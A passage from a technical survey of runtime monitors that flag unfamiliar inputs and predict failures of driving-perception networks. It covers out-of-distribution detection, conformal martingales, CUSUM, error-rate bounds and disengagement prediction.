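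Building the boxes from the test images of the known classes as well as the training images necessarily eliminated false alerts, because a box contains every image used to build it. The monitor still detected nearly as many of the new classes, which suggests that more data would reduce false alerts without making the boxes uselessly large.

### From single signs to whole street scenes

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022), a project with the carmaker Audi, adapts a related monitor to a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. Separate ranges for each class make little sense here. Unlike a photograph of a single traffic sign, a street scene may contain dozens of objects, and a pedestrian affects only the neurons for one part of the image, which changes from scene to scene. The monitor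 therefore uses a single range per neuron, the neuron's average value in training plus or minus about two standard deviations.

In almost any image some neurons fall outside such a range, so the monitor compares the share that do with the shares in 100 familiar images. For example, if 12% of neurons are out of range in a new image and only 3 of the 100 familiar images reach 12%, the new image is among the strangest 5%, so the monitor raises an alert.

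The network was trained on Cityscapes, the street scenes mentioned in the first section. On 100 new Cityscapes images, the monitor gave 3 or 6 false alerts, depending on which of two layers it used. It flagged all 100 images from KITTI and all 100 from A2D2, two other collections of driving images. On Cityscapes images with mild random noise, it flagged only 7 or 9 of 100, hardly more than without noise. This noise made the network miss many objects, though it still found large ones. With twice the noise variance, the monitor flagged 91 or 92.

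The perfect score on KITTI may overstate how well the monitor detects unfamiliar scenes, because the monitor could have been reacting to a different camera. KITTI's images also come from a car driving in a German city, so much of what they show should be familiar. The test counts every alert on these images as correct because they came from another collection, even if the network interpreted them accurately.

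### Features from a foundation model

The monitors above use the inner layers of the driving network, which a supplier may keep secret. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, instead use a vision foundation model, a separate large network trained on very varied images. It converts each camera image into several hundred numbers, called features. The monitor learns which features are common in the driving network's training images and raises an alert when a new image's features are too rare.

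The best results came from a normalizing flow, a reversible function g that reshapes the training features into a standard bell curve. The density of a new feature vector f is then

p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J(f)|

where N is the bell curve and the second factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. With one feature that averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, g(f) = (f − 10)/2 and the correction is 1/2. A value of 11 has a density of about 0.18 and a value of 16 about 0.002, so the second is some 80 times rarer. The real function is itself a neural network, because the features of street scenes don't follow a simple bell curve.

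The researchers trained the monitor on Cityscapes and tested it on images with fog, rain or unknown objects. They compared it with seven established methods that use the driving network, and with a model of the same design trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images each monitor failed to flag when set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better.

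| Unfamiliar images | Foundation model | Same design, ImageNet | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 44% | 43% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 53% | 86% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 35% | 6% |
| Artificial rain | 2% | 5% | 0% |

The foundation model's advantage is in detecting unknown objects. For fog and rain, one of the older methods was about as good. (The researchers tried many combinations of model and density method, and the one in the table was among the best, so somebody using it on new images should expect slightly less.)

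Results on artificial weather also did not predict results on real weather well. The same combination let 35% of real rain images pass, compared with 8% of real fog images, 4% of snow images and 2% of night images. Keser and colleagues suggest that artificial rain mainly looks like drops on the lens, while real rain changes the whole scene. The combination also let 36% of images with light artificial fog pass.

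They then checked whether a network makes more errors on unfamiliar images. A network trained on Cityscapes labelled every pixel of images from Indian roads. Its score, from 0 to 100, was the average overlap between its regions and the correct ones. The score was 43.6 for all the images, 44.7 for the most familiar three quarters and 49.4 for the most familiar quarter. Unfamiliarity is therefore related to error, since a random selection would have scored about 43.6. But the relation is fairly weak, and a car can't discard three quarters of its camera images to raise the score by about six points.

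### Predicting missed people

When a network misses a pedestrian, its output contains no detection of that person, and so no low confidence score for a monitor to catch. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) train a monitor on this kind of failure in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on about 64,000 photographs of people and marked a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it.

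The monitor receives the detector's inner values and the features of DINO, a foundation model. It converts each into a vector of 64 numbers and compares their directions:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for safe photographs and towards −1 for unsafe ones. A similarity below the threshold of 0.843 triggered an alert. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, which would trigger one. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a similarity near 0, so an input so unfamiliar that both networks output essentially random vectors should also trigger an alert.

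On 2,693 new photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. With each of three monitors that check only for unfamiliar detector values, the figure was at most 65.5%. The photographs were ordinary and much like the training data, and the detector missed people in them for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

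The 84.5% figure excludes everyone in the rejected photographs, and the detector still missed about one person in six in the remaining ones. Crowds may also explain part of the result. If the detector misses each person with a probability of 10%, a photograph of one person is unsafe 10% of the time and a photograph of ten people 65% of the time. A monitor that recognised only crowds would therefore appear quite effective. Comparing this monitor with a simple count of the people detected would show how much it has learned beyond recognising crowds.

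Most of the advantage disappears on unfamiliar images. The monitor raised the share of people found in photographs with rain, snow or fog from 66.1% to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best simpler monitor. The average across six unusual kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos, was 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best simpler monitor and 29.1% with no monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for such images too, which contradicts its own results. None of the photographs came from a driving dataset.

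### Missed road users in laser scans

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looks for missed objects in real driving data. It uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, and a network that finds road users in laser scans. A scan counts as an error if the network missed any road user in a corridor that reaches 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. About 15% of the test scans met this definition.

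Objects often disappear gradually, for instance as a van moves in front of a cyclist, so TRIM uses the last four scans, which span 1.5 seconds. For each scan, it computes the average, spread, maximum and two percentiles for each channel (a group of neurons) in the monitored layers. Once these figures are ready, a small network processes those from all four scans in a fraction of a millisecond.

Using four scans instead of one raised AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Busy scenes contain more objects to miss, but they also tend to contain at least one that the detector recognises with high confidence.

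The published rates and the number of test scans show what the alerts would be worth:

| Error scans flagged | Other scans flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, the probability of a missed road user rises from 15% to 18% when the monitor gives an alert, and it gives alerts most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as an extra signal that needs little computation and should be combined with other evidence. The result is discouraging for October 2026, because the monitor had 3,040 labelled error scans to learn from and was tested on the same kind of drives.

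### Making failures by degrading images

A builder with too few recorded failures can create more by degrading the data, as Vardal and colleagues (2024) do to train their monitors. For the lane-following car of the first section, a builder could take 10,000 labelled road images, add fog at five strengths and run the network on all 50,000 foggy images. Fog does not move the road, so the correct cross-track error stays the same and the foggy images need no new labels. If the network's error exceeds 0.5 metres on 6,000 of them, the monitor has 6,000 failures to learn from. It can also learn how much fog this network tolerates, which a monitor trained only on clear images cannot.

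A monitor trained on software-generated fog may learn to recognize that fog rather than real fog. Keser and colleagues object more generally to methods that need examples of the expected disturbances, because such methods become unreliable when something unexpected happens. Their own rain results support a narrower warning, that success on artificial images may not carry over to real ones. A monitor that had not trained on either kind of rain missed 2% of artificial rain images and 35% of real ones. The gap might be even wider for a monitor trained on artificial rain, so its builder would need at least some real rain images to test it.

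### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs at all?

The KITTI alerts and the missed people both bear on a disagreement about how to judge a monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge it by the wrong predictions it discards. They consider detecting unfamiliar inputs a poor proxy for this.

They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where the unfamiliar begins. When they brighten photographs in steps, the network's accuracy at one step has fallen by about 13% but is still above 80%, and it is unclear whether these photographs should count as unfamiliar. By contrast, a given prediction is either right or wrong, at least when the task is to name what an image shows.

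The other part is that, as the first section explained, a network can be right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones. This remains true even if someone defines which images count as unfamiliar. Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 brightened ones, of which it gets 180 wrong. A monitor that flags all the brightened images and only those is perfect by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 1. But it also raises 820 alerts on correct predictions and misses 50 of the 230 errors, all on familiar images.

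Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, including the box-based monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, on two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contained new classes, altered photographs and adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They found that a monitor that detects unfamiliar images very well can give a false impression of safety, and that it is not necessarily the best at detecting the network's errors. Monitors also worked better when they were built without the training images that the network misclassifies. All the images were small photographs of objects or house numbers, so the size of the effect on the road is an open question.

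Guérin and colleagues propose a way to test monitors that needs labels only for the test itself, and the datasets used for such tests already have them. All six of their monitors learned from the network's training data without any examples of failure. The best objection to the proposal is the practical point from the first section that a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs no labelled failures. Such a detector may also react to a hazard that nobody thought to collect examples of, but neither advantage counts against a proposal about testing.

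The reply is stronger against monitors that learn from failures. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor beat the best detector of unfamiliar values by 19 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but by only 1.4 on unusual ones. Training on failures therefore helped a lot with known kinds of failure and very little with new kinds. The dispute does not arise for objects of a class the network has never learned, such as the dog in the first section, because the input is unfamiliar and the network's output is also wrong.

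Dario and colleagues try to settle the dispute by giving each kind of monitor a separate task. In their 2026 test on aircraft landing, three monitors work in series around a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain, for example that it is rolling by no more than 10 degrees. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, fine detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third places boxes around the network's late-layer values, as in the method of Henzinger and colleagues, and builds them only from correct detections.

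The monitors run in this order because the first two can reject an image before the network has processed it. It also makes sense for them to check different things. When the researchers added artificial fog or blur to the test images, the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the first monitor could not detect the change. But the monitors' false alerts add up. If each of the four image checks wrongly rejected 1% of good images, independently of the others, together they would reject almost 4% of good images.

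Dario and colleagues agree with Guérin on how to score monitors. They count the wrong predictions a monitor rejects, the wrong ones it lets through and the correct ones it rejects. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for monitors that use only the input, and they want every monitor that uses a network's internal values judged against the network's errors. The rule is sensible, but the agreement isn't independent, because Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote both papers.

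### What a recording leaves out

Most of the collections in this section contain separate photographs, so they can't be used to measure a monitor's lead time. Even in nuScenes, people labelled only two scans per second, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres between labelled scans.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested how well TRIM predicts errors in later scans. AUROC was 0.692 for the current scan, 0.687 for the scan 1.5 seconds later and 0.668 for the one 2.5 seconds later. The researchers point out that these figures do not measure warning time, because an alert can count as a correct prediction even if the error began before it. For example, if the network misses a cyclist from second 10 to second 13, an alert at 10.5 seconds counts as a correct prediction for 12 seconds. To measure warning time, they would have to count only the alerts that came before the first missed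 scan.

Labels on single images also don't record whether the car could still have avoided a collision. With the braking figures from the first section, a car at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop. If its network misses a pedestrian for one second, from 80 to 60 metres away, the car can still stop in time once the network detects them. A one-second miss from 60 to 40 metres produces the same number of wrong images but leaves too little distance to stop.

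An alert cannot change what happens in a recording. The next image is always the one the car recorded on the original drive, at its original speed. If the car had braked at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds after an alert, it would have been 10 metres behind its recorded position, and the recording has no image from there at that moment. A van that hid a cyclist in the recording might no longer have done so, or the driver behind might have had to swerve.

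## What can be proved about a monitor's errors

Tests cover a limited number of drives, so a monitor that made no errors in testing may still fail on the next drive. A mathematical guarantee can bound how often this happens, as long as its assumptions hold. Most such guarantees bound the rate of false alerts, and fewer bound the rate of missed hazards.

### How many runs it takes to measure an error rate

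Suppose an engineer draws n simulated runs at random and the monitor makes the wrong decision in a share p̂ of them. The true error rate p is the share it would get wrong over endlessly many runs from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

In the proof, each run counts as 1 if the monitor was wrong and 0 if it was right. Let D be the number of errors minus the expected number, np. For any positive λ, the chance that D reaches nε is at most the average of e^(λD) divided by e^(λnε). Because the runs are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one for each run. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because each result lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − nλε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for an estimate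 that is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the 2 in front.

To know the error rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, the engineer sets both ε and the right-hand side to 0.01 and solves for n:

n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) = 5.298 / 0.0002 ≈ 26,500

A tolerance of 0.001 would require a hundred times as many runs, about 2.65 million. The inequality holds for any value of p, so it requires more runs than necessary when the monitor is very good. A monitor with an error rate of 1% would complete 459 runs without a mistake only about 1% of the time, so 459 runs without a mistake are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

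Measuring how often a monitor misses hazards takes more runs, because only runs that contain a failure count. If the network fails in one run in 100, the engineer needs 2.65 million runs to collect 26,500 failures. A search that concentrates on dangerous scenes finds failures sooner, but it chooses each scene based on earlier results, so its runs are not independent.

The engineer must also count runs, not observation windows. The simulated run divided into 35 labelled windows in an earlier section still counts as one run, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. At 35 windows per run, 26,500 windows would come from only about 760 runs.

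A simulator can meet these conditions if the program draws every scene afresh and nobody has used the test runs to train or select the monitor. The result then holds for the distribution of scenes in that program, but the error rate on the road can differ. For example, a monitor that errs in 1% of dry scenes and 20% of wet ones would have an overall error rate of about 2% if 5% of the simulated scenes were wet. In a rainy month when 40% of scenes were wet, its error rate would be 8.6%.

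The error rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. Here that distance is 0.35, so the error rate in the rainy month is guaranteed to be below 37%. This guarantee is of little use, and in practice the engineer would not know the distance.

### A majority vote among monitors

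A guarantee with 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the guarantee does not hold. Training carries a similar risk, because an unrepresentative set of examples can produce a poor monitor. One remedy is to train several monitors and raise an alert when most of them signal one.

If five monitors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least three are:

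10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five independent monitors are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. More generally, for n independent monitors with error rate p below one half, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the vote's error rate by e^(−2n(½ − p)²). At p = 10%, this bound is 20% for five monitors, far above the actual 0.9%, but only 0.12% for 21.

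The 2023 driving experiments with the small lane-keeping network compared several ways of training such ensembles and found that the ensembles had an advantage over single monitors. The accompanying theory gives an upper bound on the ensemble's estimated error that is proportional to each monitor's error rate and falls exponentially with the number of monitors.

The gain from voting depends on the monitors failing independently. If all five fail in the same 10% of situations, the vote also fails in 10%. The vote can even do worse than a single monitor. The five monitors make 0.5 errors per situation on average, and a wrong majority requires at least three, so the vote can be wrong in up to 0.5/3, or about 17%, of situations. This worst case occurs when errors always come in groups of exactly three.

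It is more realistic to assume that the monitors share some weaknesses. If all five fail in the same 4% of situations and err independently in 6.25% of the rest, each is still wrong 10% of the time. The vote is then wrong about 4.2% of the time, and adding more monitors with the same weakness could not bring this below 4%.

Monitors trained on the same features from the same simulator will probably have such a shared weakness. The driveways and side roads in the earlier example would look identical to all five. Giving each monitor different sensors should help more than giving each a different sample of the same runs. An engineer can check for shared weaknesses by counting the test runs in which at least three monitors are wrong together, though this count also needs enough runs to be reliable.

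### Activation monitors that tolerate small changes

The activation monitors of the previous section never raise an alert on an image used to build them, because they store its pattern or range. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found this guarantee insufficient on a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into points for a vehicle to drive through. Tiny changes in the light during the day could trigger alerts although nothing unusual had happened. Cheng considers a false-alert rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

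The remedy is to store, for each training image, the range of values each monitored neuron could take if the image changed slightly. The builder picks a limit Δ and computes how low and how high each neuron can go when every input value moves by up to Δ. For example, a neuron that computes 2a − b + 1 has the value 1.7 for a training image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If Δ is 0.1, the lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 + 1 = 2.0, so the monitor stores the range from 1.4 to 2.0. An on/off monitor stores both states if the range crosses the switching point.

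If a new image differs from some training image by at most Δ in every input value, the neuron values it produces lie inside the ranges stored for that training image, so the monitor raises no alert. An alert therefore proves that the new image differs from every training image by more than Δ in at least one input value.

In the laboratory, the best ordinary monitor gave false alerts on 0.62% of images. The tolerant version reduced this to 0.125% and still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. At 20 images per second, these rates would mean about 450 and 90 false alerts per hour. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alerts hardly ever raised any alert.

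The method of computing the ranges may contribute to that, because it treats each neuron separately and ignores how their values vary together. If two neurons always have equal values somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that almost any input falls within them. Cheng mentions tighter methods, and the builder can also apply Δ at a later layer, so the ranges have fewer layers in which to widen.

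A slight dimming of the whole picture may stay within Δ, but a small sideways movement of the camera does not, because pixels at the edge of a lane marking switch from dark asphalt to white paint. The guarantee also covers only false alerts. If a change smaller than Δ makes the driving network fail, as an adversarial attack can, the monitor is guaranteed to miss it.

### Conformal p-values, martingales and CUSUM

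One strange image is weak evidence that conditions have changed, so sequential tests add up the evidence from a series of images as they arrive.

The builder sets aside some familiar images, called the calibration set, and gives each a strangeness score, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The conformal p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 4 of 100 do, the p-value is 0.04. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for any strangeness score, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the images is equally probable.

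The monitor combines the p-values by placing imaginary bets that they will be low. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each image. If the p-values are evenly spread, this factor averages exactly 1, so the game is fair and the stake is a martingale. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, a result known as Doob's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler could stop on reaching 100 and come away with more than the starting stake on average, which a fair game does not allow.

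In the following invented sequence, fog begins at image 4. The last column follows the CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, under which the stake never falls below 1.

| Image | p-value | Factor | Stake | Stake under CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 10.9 | 31 |
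| 7 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 54 | 156 |

With a threshold of 100, the CUSUM rule raises an alert at image 7, while the plain martingale is still making up its losses from the clear images. After an hour of clear weather those losses would be enormous, so a car needs something like CUSUM. (Programs usually add logarithms and stop at zero, often after subtracting a fixed allowance at each step, which makes the rule less sensitive.)

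The reset weakens the guarantee. Each return to 1 starts a new game with up to a 1% chance of a false alert, so a false alert becomes almost certain over a long enough drive. The rule still guarantees an average of at least 100 images before a false alert, but that is only 5 seconds at 20 images per second. The true average may be much longer, but to guarantee at least ten hours, a builder would need a threshold of 720,000.

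Ranking can also limit missed hazards, if the builder has recorded failures to rank against. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* sets its alert threshold in this way and bounds the chance of missing a failure by

δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

where δ is the tolerated miss rate, |A| is the number of calibration examples and TV is the total variation distance between the failures used for calibration and those met in operation. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the first two terms add up to 6%. If TV is 0.2, the bound rises to 26%. The formula is unusually frank about the gap between test and use, though it gives no way to measure that gap in advance.

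### The braking study

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, tested a sequential detector on a simulated emergency braking system. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, with an average error of 6 centimetres on familiar scenes. The detector used a variational autoencoder to rebuild each image in several slightly different versions. It computed a p-value for each version, combined the p-values into a martingale for that image, and added up the martingales' logarithms over time with a CUSUM rule.

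The researchers tried three kinds of change. In the first, much heavier rain than in training pushed the distance error above 15 metres in places. In the second, the car met distances between 15 and 45 metres, which were absent from the training data. In the third, the vehicle ahead was twice the usual size. The researchers also tested a variant that gave more weight to the parts of the image that most affected the distance estimate. The ranges below cover different numbers of rebuilt versions.

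| 50 simulated episodes of each kind | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain: episodes missed | 0 | 0 |
| Distances absent from training: episodes missed | 11–14 | 2–3 |
| Double-sized vehicle: episodes missed | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar conditions: episodes with a false alert | 0 | 3–4 |

The detector made no errors in heavy rain but missed about a quarter of the episodes with unfamiliar distances. A car 30 metres away probably changes only a small part of the image, which would explain why weighting the relevant pixels helped. The weighting also caused the false alerts. Near the end of an episode, the vehicle ahead fills more of the image, so more pixels count toward the score and it rises even in familiar conditions.

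Zero errors in 50 episodes is also limited evidence of reliability, because a detector that fails in 5.8% of episodes would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 50.

The 1% limit from the betting argument does not apply here because the rebuilt versions of an image all share its peculiarities, so their p-values tend to be low together. If a familiar image is among the strangest 4%, ten versions could each have a p-value near 0.04, and with the bets in the table above the stake would reach 2.5¹⁰, about 9,500, on that one image. For each image, the study's rule subtracts 4 from the logarithm of the martingale, and it raises an alert when the sum of the results passes 40. Eight such images in a row would be enough, which takes 0.4 seconds at the system's 20 images per second.

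Using one version per image would not restore the guarantee, because consecutive images resemble each other. A long shadow across the road might produce 40 strange images in two seconds, which together provide little more evidence than one. Two of the same researchers, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), later acknowledged this problem in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*. They write that martingale methods for several inputs do not apply directly to such systems, because the inputs are correlated in time and not exchangeable. They describe their own ways of using several examples as heuristic, so the support for them is experimental. In their braking simulations the delay was under one second, with very few false alerts, and they also report good results on real seasonal driving data from Ford.

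### Guessing which image is newer

Treating a whole journey as one piece of evidence removes much of the correlation. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) takes one random image from each journey and pairs it with an older image, and a small neural network predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed and the journeys are exchangeable, either order is equally likely, so any network has exactly a 50% chance of being right. Frequent success is therefore evidence of a change. The network keeps training on new images as they arrive, so it can learn to detect changes that nobody foresaw.

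The detector again keeps a stake, which it multiplies by about 1.46 after a correct guess and 0.54 after a wrong one. These factors average to 1, so if the detector alerts when the stake reaches 100, the chance of an alert is at most 1% if nothing ever changes. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing as day turned into night. The alert came after 14 journeys on average, compared with 161 for an older conformal method. That was 5:12 p.m. in the simulation, about an hour before the aircraft began to leave the runway consistently. The method detected the change in all 100 trials and gave 2 false alerts in 300 trials without a change, which is consistent with the 1% limit. In a test with a small robot practising docking with a target that gradually faded, the alert came on the 21st attempt and the first failure on the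 30th.

A car used for commuting could take a week to make 13 journeys. The method could reveal that a fleet's cameras are slowly clouding over, but it cannot warn of a hazard at the next junction, and Luo and colleagues rule out using it to intervene during a journey. Road journeys are also not exchangeable over a year, because the images change every autumn. The detector would correctly report that change whether or not the driving network had trouble with autumn conditions.

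The guarantee doesn't cover missed changes. Luo and colleagues point out that an adversary free to choose any change can always find one that a given algorithm misses. They consider such changes unlikely in practice, but a faint natural change can also escape detection. With the multipliers above, the stake tends to shrink unless the network guesses right more than 62% of the time. A change that lets it guess right 60% of the time might never cause an alert, however long the change lasts. Smaller bets would catch it but would react more slowly to an obvious change.

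### Changes in the errors of a trajectory predictor

Cars also use networks to forecast where surrounding vehicles will go. Unlike an estimate of cross-track error, such a forecast can be checked a few seconds later, when the car observes what the other vehicle did. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (March 2026), Guo and Su monitor the resulting sequence of errors.

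Guo and Su find that even in familiar traffic, the errors switch between a low level in routine flow and a high level in complicated situations. The chance of a switch at each step ranges from about 0.15 on a highway to 0.9 among many pedestrians. A simple threshold would flag these ordinary switches as a real change. Their detector therefore uses pairs of consecutive errors, which also capture how often the level switches. It groups the pairs into blocks of 50 and measures the distance between each block and the pairs seen in training.

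A CUSUM rule subtracts an allowance of 0.05 from each of these distances and adds up the results, resetting the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. Suppose five blocks have distances of 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.17. The running sum is then 0, 0.01, 0, 0.10 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.2 gives an alert at the fifth block.

The monitor raises an alert when the sum reaches a threshold b. In ordinary traffic the sum tends to fall, and only an improbable series of strange blocks can raise it to b. After a real change it rises steadily. The theory shows that the average time to a false alert is at least 50e^(qb), where q is a positive constant, while the average delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to b. Doubling b therefore roughly doubles the delay but squares the exponential factor in the lower bound on the time to a false alert.

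The proof assumes that the error levels switch according to fixed probabilities, that every switch is possible, and that the change is large enough to stand out from the noise in a block. In driving, the switching probabilities are fixed only within one type of road. A detector calibrated on highways could raise an alert in a town just because error levels switch more often there.

The published settings also fit the proof's assumptions poorly. Guo and Su set the allowance to the average distance in familiar traffic, so the sum does not tend to fall there, as the exponential guarantee requires. In some tests they report delays of about 17 steps, which is shorter than one block. They may have used overlapping blocks in those tests, since they mention a sliding window when discussing computing time, but the theorems cover only separate blocks.

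In tests on three real driving datasets, NGSIM, nuScenes and ApolloScape, the detector reacted 15–35% sooner than the best earlier sequential method at a similar rate of false alerts. Its AUROC was 0.93 on highways and 0.84 in dense city traffic, compared with 0.88 and 0.77. The researchers created the changes artificially by shifting recorded positions by at most 1 metre, and by half a metre on average, which raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They intended these shifts to represent snow, faulty sensors and similar hazards, but the data contained no such hazards to compare them with.

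Since the detector waits for forecasts to turn out wrong, it suits a lasting change such as snowfall better than a single dangerous junction.

### How far a forecast can be wrong

A monitor can instead predict where the car will be by extrapolating its motion. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) fits a polynomial to the last few positions and other measured states, extends it into the future and proves a limit on the error. In the simplest case, the monitor assumes constant speed. If the true acceleration never exceeds 5 metres per second squared, the predicted position after t seconds is off by at most ½ × 5 × t², plus an error from estimating the speed. The first term is 0.6 metres after half a second and 15.6 metres after 2.5 seconds, which is the warning time the braking car in the first section needs.

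Higher-degree polynomials follow a smooth bend better, and in the researchers' tests on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, they predicted violations more accurately than time-to-collision. But the proof requires smooth motion. A controller built from ReLU neurons does not strictly meet this condition because its response has kinks, and a perception error that suddenly turns the steering wheel violates it in a more dangerous way. The forecast still works when the condition isn't met, but its error has no guaranteed limit.

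### Cautious risk estimates from Markov models

The robust Markov models of Skurka and colleagues have a guarantee about underestimated risk. These models store a range for each probability and report the highest risk the ranges allow.

The standard of comparison is an ideal monitor, which has the exact probabilities but receives the same limited observations. Suppose a car is waiting to turn and its sensors show a clear gap. In 3% of such cases a van hides a motorcycle, and turning then leads to a collision 40% of the time. The ideal monitor calculates a risk of 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2% whether or not a motorcycle is there, because a hidden motorcycle does not change the observation. If the learned range for the probability of a hidden motorcycle is 1% to 5%, the robust monitor uses the upper end and calculates 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%.

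Skurka and colleagues prove that the robust monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one if the true probabilities all lie within the learned ranges. This is because the monitor reports the highest risk across a set of models that includes the true one. They also prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit.

There is a gap between these two results, because the ranges can exclude the true probability when data are finite. In the example from the section on training in simulation, the starting range is 0.01 to 0.99 and the weight is 10. If the true probability of a dangerous step is 0.25 but 100 visits include only 17 dangerous steps, the upper end of the range becomes (10 × 0.99 + 17)/110 = 0.245, just below the true value. About 4% of such samples include 17 or fewer dangerous steps, and in those cases the monitor can underestimate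 the risk. A builder could close the gap by using Hoeffding's inequality to set the width of the ranges, but this would widen them and produce more alerts.

Both proofs also assume that the model contains every relevant state of the system, but no list of states will capture everything that influences road users at a junction. Convergence can be too slow to help. In an aircraft-landing test with 10,760 states, every method that Skurka and colleagues tried, including their own, still gave risk estimates far from the ideal monitor's.

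## Evidence from public roads

A driving network good enough for public roads fails only occasionally, so collecting enough failures to train or test a monitor takes a lot of driving. Carmakers with test fleets have this data. Researchers elsewhere mostly use published driving datasets, and regulators mostly use crash reports.

### The seconds before a driver takes over

BMW's prototype cars drive themselves on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the car's own safety checks hand back control. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich used recordings from these cars to train a monitor that predicts disengagements. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), they report that it predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than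 85% accuracy, at a false-positive rate of 20%, on 14 hours of automated driving.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the data in more detail. They came from six months of test drives on city streets and highways near Munich, in sunshine, rain, fog and snow, and contain 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and randomly picked an equal number of ten-second clips from undisturbed driving. Together these 5,098 clips last 14.2 hours. The "14 hours" is therefore the total length of the clips, and the test drives must have lasted far longer.

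The monitor combines two models, each using a three-second window of data. The state model receives the car's speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration. The image model receives the differences between camera images taken one second apart, which make moving cars stand out and mostly remove the unchanging background. Each model outputs a probability of failure, and the monitor averages the two. If the image model gives 0.7 and the state model 0.4, the average is 0.55, which is above a threshold of 0.5. The monitor also averages its results over the last three seconds, so a brief jump in the average does not trigger an alert.

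Kuhn and colleagues found that the image model recognises difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds before a disengagement, while the state model reacts to sudden braking or swerving just before it.

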